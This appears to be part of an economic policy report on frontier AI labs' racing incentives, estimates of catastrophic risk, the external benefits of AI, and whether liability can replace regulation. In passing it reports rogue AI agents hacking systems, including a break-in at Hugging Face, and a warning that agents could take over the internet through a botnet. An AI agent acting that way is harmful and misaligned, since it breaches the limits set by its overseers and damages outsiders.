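When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team faces a tradeoff: less safety improves its chance of winning but makes a win more likely to end in disaster. Each team therefore chooses a safety level equal to the range of skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of one. If skill ranges from zero to one and enmity is one, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

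However, more competitors do not always increase the chance of disaster. Suppose that each team knows only its own skill, that enmity is 0.5 and that skill ranges from zero to five, so cutting corners matters less. Going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in this version and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

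Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase risk. In the two-team example with a 50% risk, letting both teams see each other's skill raises the risk to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more chances. The model doesn't let teams respond later to what they have learned, which affects the result.

The model leaves out the public, so all of its danger comes from how rivalry affects the teams' own choices. It also assumes a single winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, were more careful on that point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They noted that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. They presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

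They also distinguished the race from the external harm. They pointed out that a price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it but benefits customers, and that competition law exists partly to stop firms from escaping it. Labs that complain of being trapped in a race therefore have no automatic claim to help. This race is a public concern because of the harm to outsiders.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the two-lab table:

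- a large gain when both are careful, here $30 billion each
- a small loss for a careful lab whose rival hurries, here $20 billion
- a small gain from hurrying while the rival is careful, here $10 billion
- a large shared loss when both hurry, here $10 billion each compared with both being careful.

The fifth is trust, which would not be enough with these numbers, since a lab certain its rival would be cautious would still earn more by hurrying. Trust helps when the labs expect to deal with each other again or value safety for its own sake.

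Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, competition is safe when the law sets a high enough minimum standard for safety. They did not test this explanation against others.

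### Recent models, including some that favour competition

Rivalry can also restrain firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and each firm holds back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

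Suppose each firm's profits grow by 6% a year if the firms race, and by 3% if they go half as fast to keep level with safety knowledge. If racing brings a constant yearly chance of disaster, both firms earn more by holding back only when that chance exceeds about 3%, so at 1% they earn more by racing. But if a disaster does $950 billion of harm to others, as in the first example, a 1% yearly chance costs the public an expected $9.5 billion a year. "Low" risk in this model means low compared with the firms' profits, and the firms don't count other people's losses.

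Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival notices and responds. Openness about internal models helps keep firms careful when they can respond to each other, but if the race ends before anyone can respond, openness may only show the leader how close its rival is.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure separately the forces behind a race. The model has three labs and covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake.

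The test is how much danger a further month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Gan measures danger by a running total of risk, on which a month is worth 1% if it lowers the total by 0.01. Labs deciding together would accept a month worth 0.25%. A lab deciding alone demands 8.3%, which breaks down as follows:

| Reason for demanding more | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Impatience, which labs deciding together share | 0.25% |
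| Ignoring the danger to the other two labs | 0.50% |
| Improving its own chance of the prize | 7.5% |

The labs race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the prize incentive just strong enough to make labs devote half their computing power to research, so the prize's large contribution follows mostly from that choice, as Gan acknowledges. With a starting figure of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the prize explains less than half of it on average. The common rule would cut research to 0.06% of computing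 power, close to a complete halt. This rule is the best choice for the labs themselves, and counting customers' benefits or the public's losses would change it.

If only one lab slowed to the speed set by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds every lab. The other two labs would also slow down a little, though they might speed up instead if the prize were smaller. Labs also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. A rule that only requires more safety work may therefore achieve less than it seems to.

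The risk Gan calculates also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. By Gan's account, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. But Gan also found that labs would slow to the pace they would choose jointly if they all published every advance immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so this is a limiting case.

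These models deal mostly with speed and less with safety budgets. Gan assumes that a fixed share of computing power goes to safety. Fudenberg and Koh take the growth of safety knowledge as given, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), whose two players represent the United States and China.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines safety budgets and finds that competition has a better effect. In it, one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses reputation, so each has a reason to train its copy further. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on this than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work from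 them. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. Competition is useful for these errors because the business that causes the harm suffers for it through its customers.

Experiments provide limited evidence of how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants as rival developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later paper that uses the same game, describes the rules. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices raise the player's own chance of losing everything at the end, but not the opponent's.

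Participants turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind. The researchers' preregistered comparison of higher and lower risk levels did not give the result they had predicted. These results count against the hope that firms will slow down once the danger is high enough, because the players faced the danger themselves. But people in a short game are poor stand-ins for companies with boards, lawyers and months to decide, and the game includes no harm to outsiders.

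### How Anthropic behaved in 2026

From 2023 Anthropic had a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and it committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

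The reasoning combines the claim that caution is expensive for a company whose rivals don't share it with the claim that caution by one company does the public no good. The two-lab table supports the first claim but contradicts the second. When A is careful and B hurries, the public's expected loss is $90 billion instead of $180 billion. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint lowers the risk, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic's conclusion depends on the further assumption that its presence at the frontier makes other companies' models safer by enough to outweigh the risk it adds. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the collective action problem.

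Anthropic still promised to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it would match them. A player in the two-lab game would do the same if it were willing to be careful but unwilling to be the only one.

The old promise was also less firm than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They add that the company kept its existing safeguards but weakened its commitment to stronger ones in future. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they thought the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level.

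Anthropic also justified the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness, and that no company acting alone could meet the strictest security standard Anthropic had considered. The February change is consistent with the race models but does not prove them, because rivalry was only one of several pressures and a company that simply wanted to keep selling would also have blamed its competitors.

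Later in the year, two developers paused training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios, and in August its largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies paused after visible failures, when a company has its own reasons to find out what went wrong.

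Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain in that way. On November 30, eleven days after the company went public, Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would use the time to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

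If the delay is what it appears to be, it counts against the simplest version of the two-lab table, in which hurrying is always the better choice. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, and one commenter asked whether the company had merely finished one round of training and would use its chips for the next stage of work on those models. Anthropic kept selling its current products throughout, so it will lose sales only if the next model arrives late and customers go elsewhere.

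Some of the safety work done during the delay is also work that a selfish company would want. A stolen model is a loss to its owner as well as a danger to others, so the $1.6 billion that the developer in the first example spends unprompted would cover part of the work on better security. Alignment work also makes a model more useful to customers. Amodei does not consider voluntary restraint sufficient, and he asks for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts there that commercial competition drives a real race to the bottom, although he thinks that companies also copy one another's good practices. A six-week delay may be longer than profit alone would justify but still shorter than the public would choose. Deciding whether it is too short would require estimating the harm that the delay prevents and the benefits that it postpones.

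## Estimating the external costs and the external benefits

The expected cost of an AI harm is its probability times the loss, with any deaths converted into dollars. US agencies convert them using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Suppose an attack on hospital computers has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any year, and would kill 1,000 people and do $5 billion of damage. At $10 million each, the deaths count as $10 billion, so the total loss is $15 billion and the expected cost is $30 million a year.

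The $10 million value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and it works badly for large risks. A person who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk usually cannot pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, and almost nobody would agree to die for $10 million.

The discount rate matters less for a harm five years away than for one fifty years away. If the $15 billion attack is five years away, its present value is $13.6 billion at a 2% rate and $10.7 billion at 7%. The rate therefore matters less for AI than for climate change, since most people who worry about AI expect the danger within a few decades.

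The probability is harder. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count, so analysts ask experts.

### Expert estimates of the probability

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers, and using it would make the expected loss about three times as large. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a similar question, the mean before the event was 50.5%, which probably reflects who goes to such events.

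The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put more precise questions to its 339 members, who come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

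| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%.

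Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported more alarming figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. If governments and companies carried on as before, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons, was 21.5%, falling to about 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

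These percentages are hard to turn into dollars. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, but so do a million deaths, which amount to $10 trillion at $10 million a life. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of $10 billion or $1 trillion. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities should not be added. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

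Other estimates give a loss without a probability. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that, within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but this is one executive's judgement and he showed no calculation. If the damage were $300 billion, the expected cost would be $3 billion at a 1% chance and $30 billion at 10%.

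Ordinary crime may cost as much, even without a catastrophe. In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. The median expert on the panel expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of what faster progress would add to one year's losses. Much of that would fall on people who never dealt with the developer.

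### How much danger faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. He valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. The 1% risk therefore costs 6% of consumption (1% × 6), less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2% a year, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once.

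As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from 10% more consumption. At some point, even a 1% risk of death is too high. That point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, so Jones tried three assumptions about that rate, all with a 1% yearly risk.

| Effect of doubling consumption | Years of AI-driven growth worth having | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
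|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds the same satisfaction | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Closes half the gap to a ceiling on satisfaction | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Closes three-quarters of the gap | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones said that he had made up the 1% and 2% risks. The model does show that the acceptable risk depends heavily on people's preferences, since it changes from 2% to 33% under different reasonable assumptions about them.

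In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI, and growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises growth and then if it also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Effect of doubling consumption | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | With the death rate halved as well |
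|---|---|---|
| Adds almost the same satisfaction each time | 35% | 57% |
| Closes half the gap to a ceiling | 4.9% | 29% |
| Closes three-quarters of the gap | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If satisfaction has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth is worth little. In the middle row, an average American's satisfaction starts at six and cannot exceed seven, so infinite wealth tomorrow would raise it by one-sixth. After Jones's discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the largest acceptable risk is 7.1%.

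This ceiling does not apply to longer lives, since another year of life directly offsets a risk of death. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, strengthens both effects. It reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake if everyone dies. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

The high limits thus depend on a medical advance much larger than the expert panel expects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Those ten extra years are a large benefit, but Jones assumed a hundred extra years.

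Jones also compared adopting AI with never adopting it, and noted that waiting for safer AI might be better than either. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing for safety work and growth from sources other than AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting high risks. If two years of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it may well be worth doing even for a society that would accept a 29% risk.

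### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took AI development as given and calculated how much society should spend on making it safer. The paper began with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output while people limited their activity. A 1% risk of death from AI would be worse. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

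Complete protection would be worth at most that sum, so Jones also had to assume how much spending would reduce the risk. In his main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. If people care only about their own lives, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

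| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

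Jones then ran 10 million combinations of assumptions, with risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output, or about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States. In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, making safety spending one-fifth as effective is enough to bring the best amount down to zero.

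The 8.1% figure is a poor guide for setting a budget, because nobody has measured how effective such spending is and it is hard to imagine what AI safety work could use $2.3 trillion a year. But the calculation shows that a 1% risk justifies very large spending if effective safety measures are available, even for people who care nothing about future generations. Jones concluded that society is very likely spending too little. He added that AI labs' actions have huge externalities, but he did not model how labs behave.

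### Small chances of extreme loss

An estimate based on likely harms can miss most of the cost. Suppose a $10 billion accident has a 10% chance each year. Accidents ten times as large are rarer, and the total cost depends on how much rarer they are.

| Size of loss | Yearly chance if each step is 20 times rarer | Expected cost | Yearly chance if each step is 5 times rarer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
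| $10bn | 10% | $1.0bn | 10% | $1bn |
| $100bn | 0.5% | $0.5bn | 2% | $2bn |
| $1tn | 0.025% | $0.25bn | 0.4% | $4bn |
| $10tn | 0.00125% | $0.125bn | 0.08% | $8bn |

If each step is 20 times rarer than the one before, the total stays below $2 billion no matter how many rows the analyst adds. If each step is only 5 times rarer, the worst accident in the table adds more to the total than all the others together, and the next row would add twice as much as that accident. Statisticians call such risks fat-tailed.

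Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that having little evidence about a danger raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes, because one cannot rule out that the danger is much greater than it looks. In some cases, this increase is enough to outweigh the effect of discounting. Experts have even less evidence about AI catastrophes than about climate change.

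He also proved that under certain conditions the expected loss has no upper limit, a result he called the Dismal Theorem. Taken literally, the theorem would justify almost any precaution, since even a tiny reduction in the risk would be worth any price. A government could use it to justify spending its whole budget on AI safety, but the same argument would justify spending it all on preventing engineered diseases or asteroid impacts. Delaying AI might even increase those other dangers if AI would have helped to prevent them. William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, emphasised that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk.

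Capping the loss keeps the expected cost finite, but the estimate still depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing them would have an expected cost of $3.4 billion a year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would have an expected cost of $3.4 trillion. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to include extreme outcomes in the analysis, but it does not show how much a government should spend.

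Arguments based on the vast number of people who might live in the future have a similar weakness. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that one such argument would require reducing extinction risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, a policy no democratic government could adopt. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

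### What a rule must achieve to break even

OMB recommends break-even analysis when the size of a benefit is unknown. The method does not require analysts to settle on one probability. Suppose a rule for frontier AI costs $5 billion a year and a life is valued at $12 million.

| Harm | Loss | Cut in the yearly chance that would pay for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide attack | $300bn | 1.7 percentage points |
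| Economic disaster | $1tn | 0.5 points |
| A million deaths | $12tn | 0.04 points |
| Death of one American in ten | $408tn | 0.001 points |

For the $1 trillion loss, a rule that costs $5 billion must cut the yearly chance of the loss by at least 0.5 percentage points ($5 billion divided by $1 trillion) to be worth its cost. If the yearly chance is only 0.2%, even eliminating the risk would not justify the rule on this ground. If the chance is 2%, the rule must remove a quarter of it.

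In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. The rule would pay for itself by preventing about one-thirtieth of that increase in risk if such an epidemic would kill a million Americans, or about a third if it would kill 100,000.

A very small reduction in the risk of the worst catastrophes would justify the rule's $5 billion cost. The expert panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly, or about 0.2% a year. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, removing less than 1% of that risk would be enough. If the panel's estimate were ten times too high, the rule would still need to remove only about 6% of the risk.

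This shifts the dispute from how dangerous AI is to whether a given rule works. Saeri and colleagues provide a little evidence, since their experts thought cost-effective precautions would cut the five-year chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, or two points a year. That cut is worth $2 billion a year if the catastrophe costs $100 billion, which is less than the rule costs, but $240 billion a year if it kills a million people. However, the experts were not judging a specific set of precautions, and each may have imagined a different one. Regulators also make mistakes, and a badly designed rule could cost $5 billion a year without reducing the risk.

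The $5 billion has to cover all of the rule's costs, including paperwork, testing, and the benefits people lose if the rule delays useful products.

### Benefits that developers do not collect

Developers don't collect most of the value of what they invent. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar United States kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations. Most of the rest went to customers. Innovators collected about 7% at first, but their share shrank over time.

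AI users also seem to gain more than they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50, while half would accept about $11. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, the average comes to $172 billion a year. Nguyen (2026), in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

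For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on such tools in 2025. Their own figure could be too high because it comes from a hypothetical question. It could also be too low, because 12% of users turned down even $500 and the researchers counted no value above that amount.

The gains to the wider economy are less certain. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. In today's economy, 1.5% is more than $400 billion a year. The expert panel is more optimistic about rapid AI progress, with a median forecast of 5% yearly growth for advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

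Only some of these gains are positive externalities. Someone who pays $20 for a service worth $100 to them gains $80 from a voluntary purchase, and workers and shareholders receive part of any economic growth as income. The external benefit is clearer when a rival learns from a developer's published research, or when a patient who has never used AI receives a drug that AI helped discover. Even so, a developer that collects only a small part of the value it creates will turn down some projects that are worthwhile for society.

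### Why the benefits and harms need not cancel

External harms can justify regulation even when the external benefits are larger, so an analyst should not decide whether to regulate by subtracting one from the other. For example, a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, which is a good reason for government to subsidise vaccines, but this benefit does not excuse a manufacturer from checking them for contamination.

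Suppose each use of an AI service brings outsiders $10 of benefit and $4 of expected harm, and a safeguard costing $1 would cut the harm to $1. Outsiders gain a net $6 without the safeguard and $9 with it. After subtracting the safeguard's cost, requiring it makes society $2 better off per use. The external benefit may also justify a subsidy to increase use of the service. A government can therefore promote AI use for its external benefits while requiring safeguards to reduce its external harms.

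Reducing the external costs of frontier AI conflicts with gaining its external benefits when the only way to reduce the harm is to build less or build more slowly. Slowing down postpones the benefits along with the danger, so in that case an analyst has to weigh one against the other.

The gains to American users rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. If everything behind that rise had arrived a month later, users would have lost about $5.6 billion over a year, slightly more than the rule costs in the break-even example. Delaying new models would probably cost less, because people can start using existing models while they wait for better ones. Nguyen found that the growth since March came from new users, while the value of the tools to the average user fell slightly.

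The harm from delay could be far larger in health. The median expert on the panel expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Postponing that improvement by a year would eventually lead to about 1.15 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.14 percentage points. The panel puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, far more than the required reduction. However, many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered with AI would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, and they blamed poverty and inadequate health systems for the high death tolls.

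The case for delay is much weaker under Jones's assumption that AI halves the death rate. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths, it would have to reduce the chance of the same catastrophe by almost four percentage points, which is most of the 5% chance the experts give it. Many of the 30 million would be old and would gain fewer years than the victims of a catastrophe would lose, so the required reduction would be smaller if measured in years of life.

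Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a much smaller case. If it delayed improvements across the whole industry by six weeks for a year, American users would lose up to $8 billion. With each life valued at $12 million, that delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an accident that kills a million people by about 0.06 percentage points. One company's delay costs less because customers can switch to its rivals, but for the same reason it reduces the danger less.

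## Checking whether liability, insurance and reputation are enough

Even a large external harm does not call for a new rule if developers already have to pay for it. In September 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that normal market and liability mechanisms can handle the dangers developers warn about. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

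Bargaining will not make developers pay for harm to outsiders. A bank that buys an AI agent can ask its supplier for a warranty, but the billions of people outside the sale have no contract to negotiate. Hugging Face began asking OpenAI for compensation only after the break-in. By then, the amount a victim can get depends mostly on what a court would award.

### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

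In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits rather than safety rules. Lawsuits work better when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. They also cost less to run, since courts act only after something goes wrong. Safety rules work better when a firm could not pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued.

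| | Break-in at one company | Epidemic started with a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer about its model, government about likely attackers |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes | No |
| Would it face a suit? | Yes, if the victim learns whose model it was | Perhaps not, because investigators may never trace the attack to a model |
| What would the courts have to handle? | One claim | Millions of claims in many countries |

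Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. Sacks's position is therefore reasonable for break-ins like those in 2026, if victims find out who was responsible, but much weaker for an epidemic.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally better than using either alone. This is because regulators know too little about the risk, and firms may escape a suit or be unable to pay.

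### A developer that cannot pay

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because they have no more to lose. An electric utility with $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

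The developer in the earlier example has the same problem. Its model starts with a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $50 billion and other people $950 billion. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, but the company is worth only $100 billion. The accident destroys half of that, so the victims collect $50 billion, or about five cents for each dollar of harm.

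| Situation | Loss the developer counts | Safety spending | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50bn | $1.6bn | 2% |
| Liable for everything, with $100bn to lose | $100bn | $2.3bn | 1% |
| Able to pay in full, but victims can trace only one accident in four | $288bn | $3.4bn | 0.35% |
| Able to pay in full, and always has to | $1,000bn | $4.6bn | 0.1% |

In this example, liability leads the developer to spend about $0.7 billion more on safety, which reduces society's expected loss by $10 billion. Reducing the risk further, from 1% to 0.1%, would cost another $2.3 billion and reduce the expected loss by another $9 billion, but the developer has no reason to do it because it would lose everything in an accident either way.

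A richer company, worth $1 trillion, would choose the 0.1% risk in this example, since an accident could cost its shareholders the full $1 trillion. However, some disasters cost more than any company is worth. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For a disaster of that size, a company with $1 trillion to lose would accept sixteen times the best level of risk.

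The result also depends on what victims have to prove. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence can give a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care frees it from liability.

In the example, if a court treats $4.6 billion of safety spending as reasonable care, a developer with $390 billion to lose would spend that much under negligence, but only $3.7 billion under strict liability. A developer with $100 billion to lose would still choose to be negligent, because reasonable care costs it about $4.7 billion, including the small remaining risk to itself. Spending $2.3 billion and accepting a 1% chance of ruin costs it $3.3 billion on average.

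Negligence has this advantage only if courts know what reasonable care is. Judges can look to established practice in surgery or bridge-building, but much of the practice in frontier AI is a year or two old, and the developers set most of it.

### Proposed repairs to liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main tool for governing frontier AI. Weil favours strict liability, partly because a negligence rule would only require developers to adopt safety practices that already exist. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable, and a developer that pays for all the harm its systems cause has a reason to look for new methods. Strict liability would also be easier for courts to apply, since they would not need to define reasonable care in a highly technical field.

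The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the expected harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would earn its developer $3 billion and bring other people $27 billion in benefits, but would still cause $4 billion in expected harm after every worthwhile precaution. Strict liability turns the developer's $3 billion profit into a $1 billion loss, so the developer drops the model and society loses a net gain of $26 billion. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly, through grants or prizes, while still charging developers for the harm. That is right in principle, but a government that introduced the liability without the subsidies could do more harm than good.

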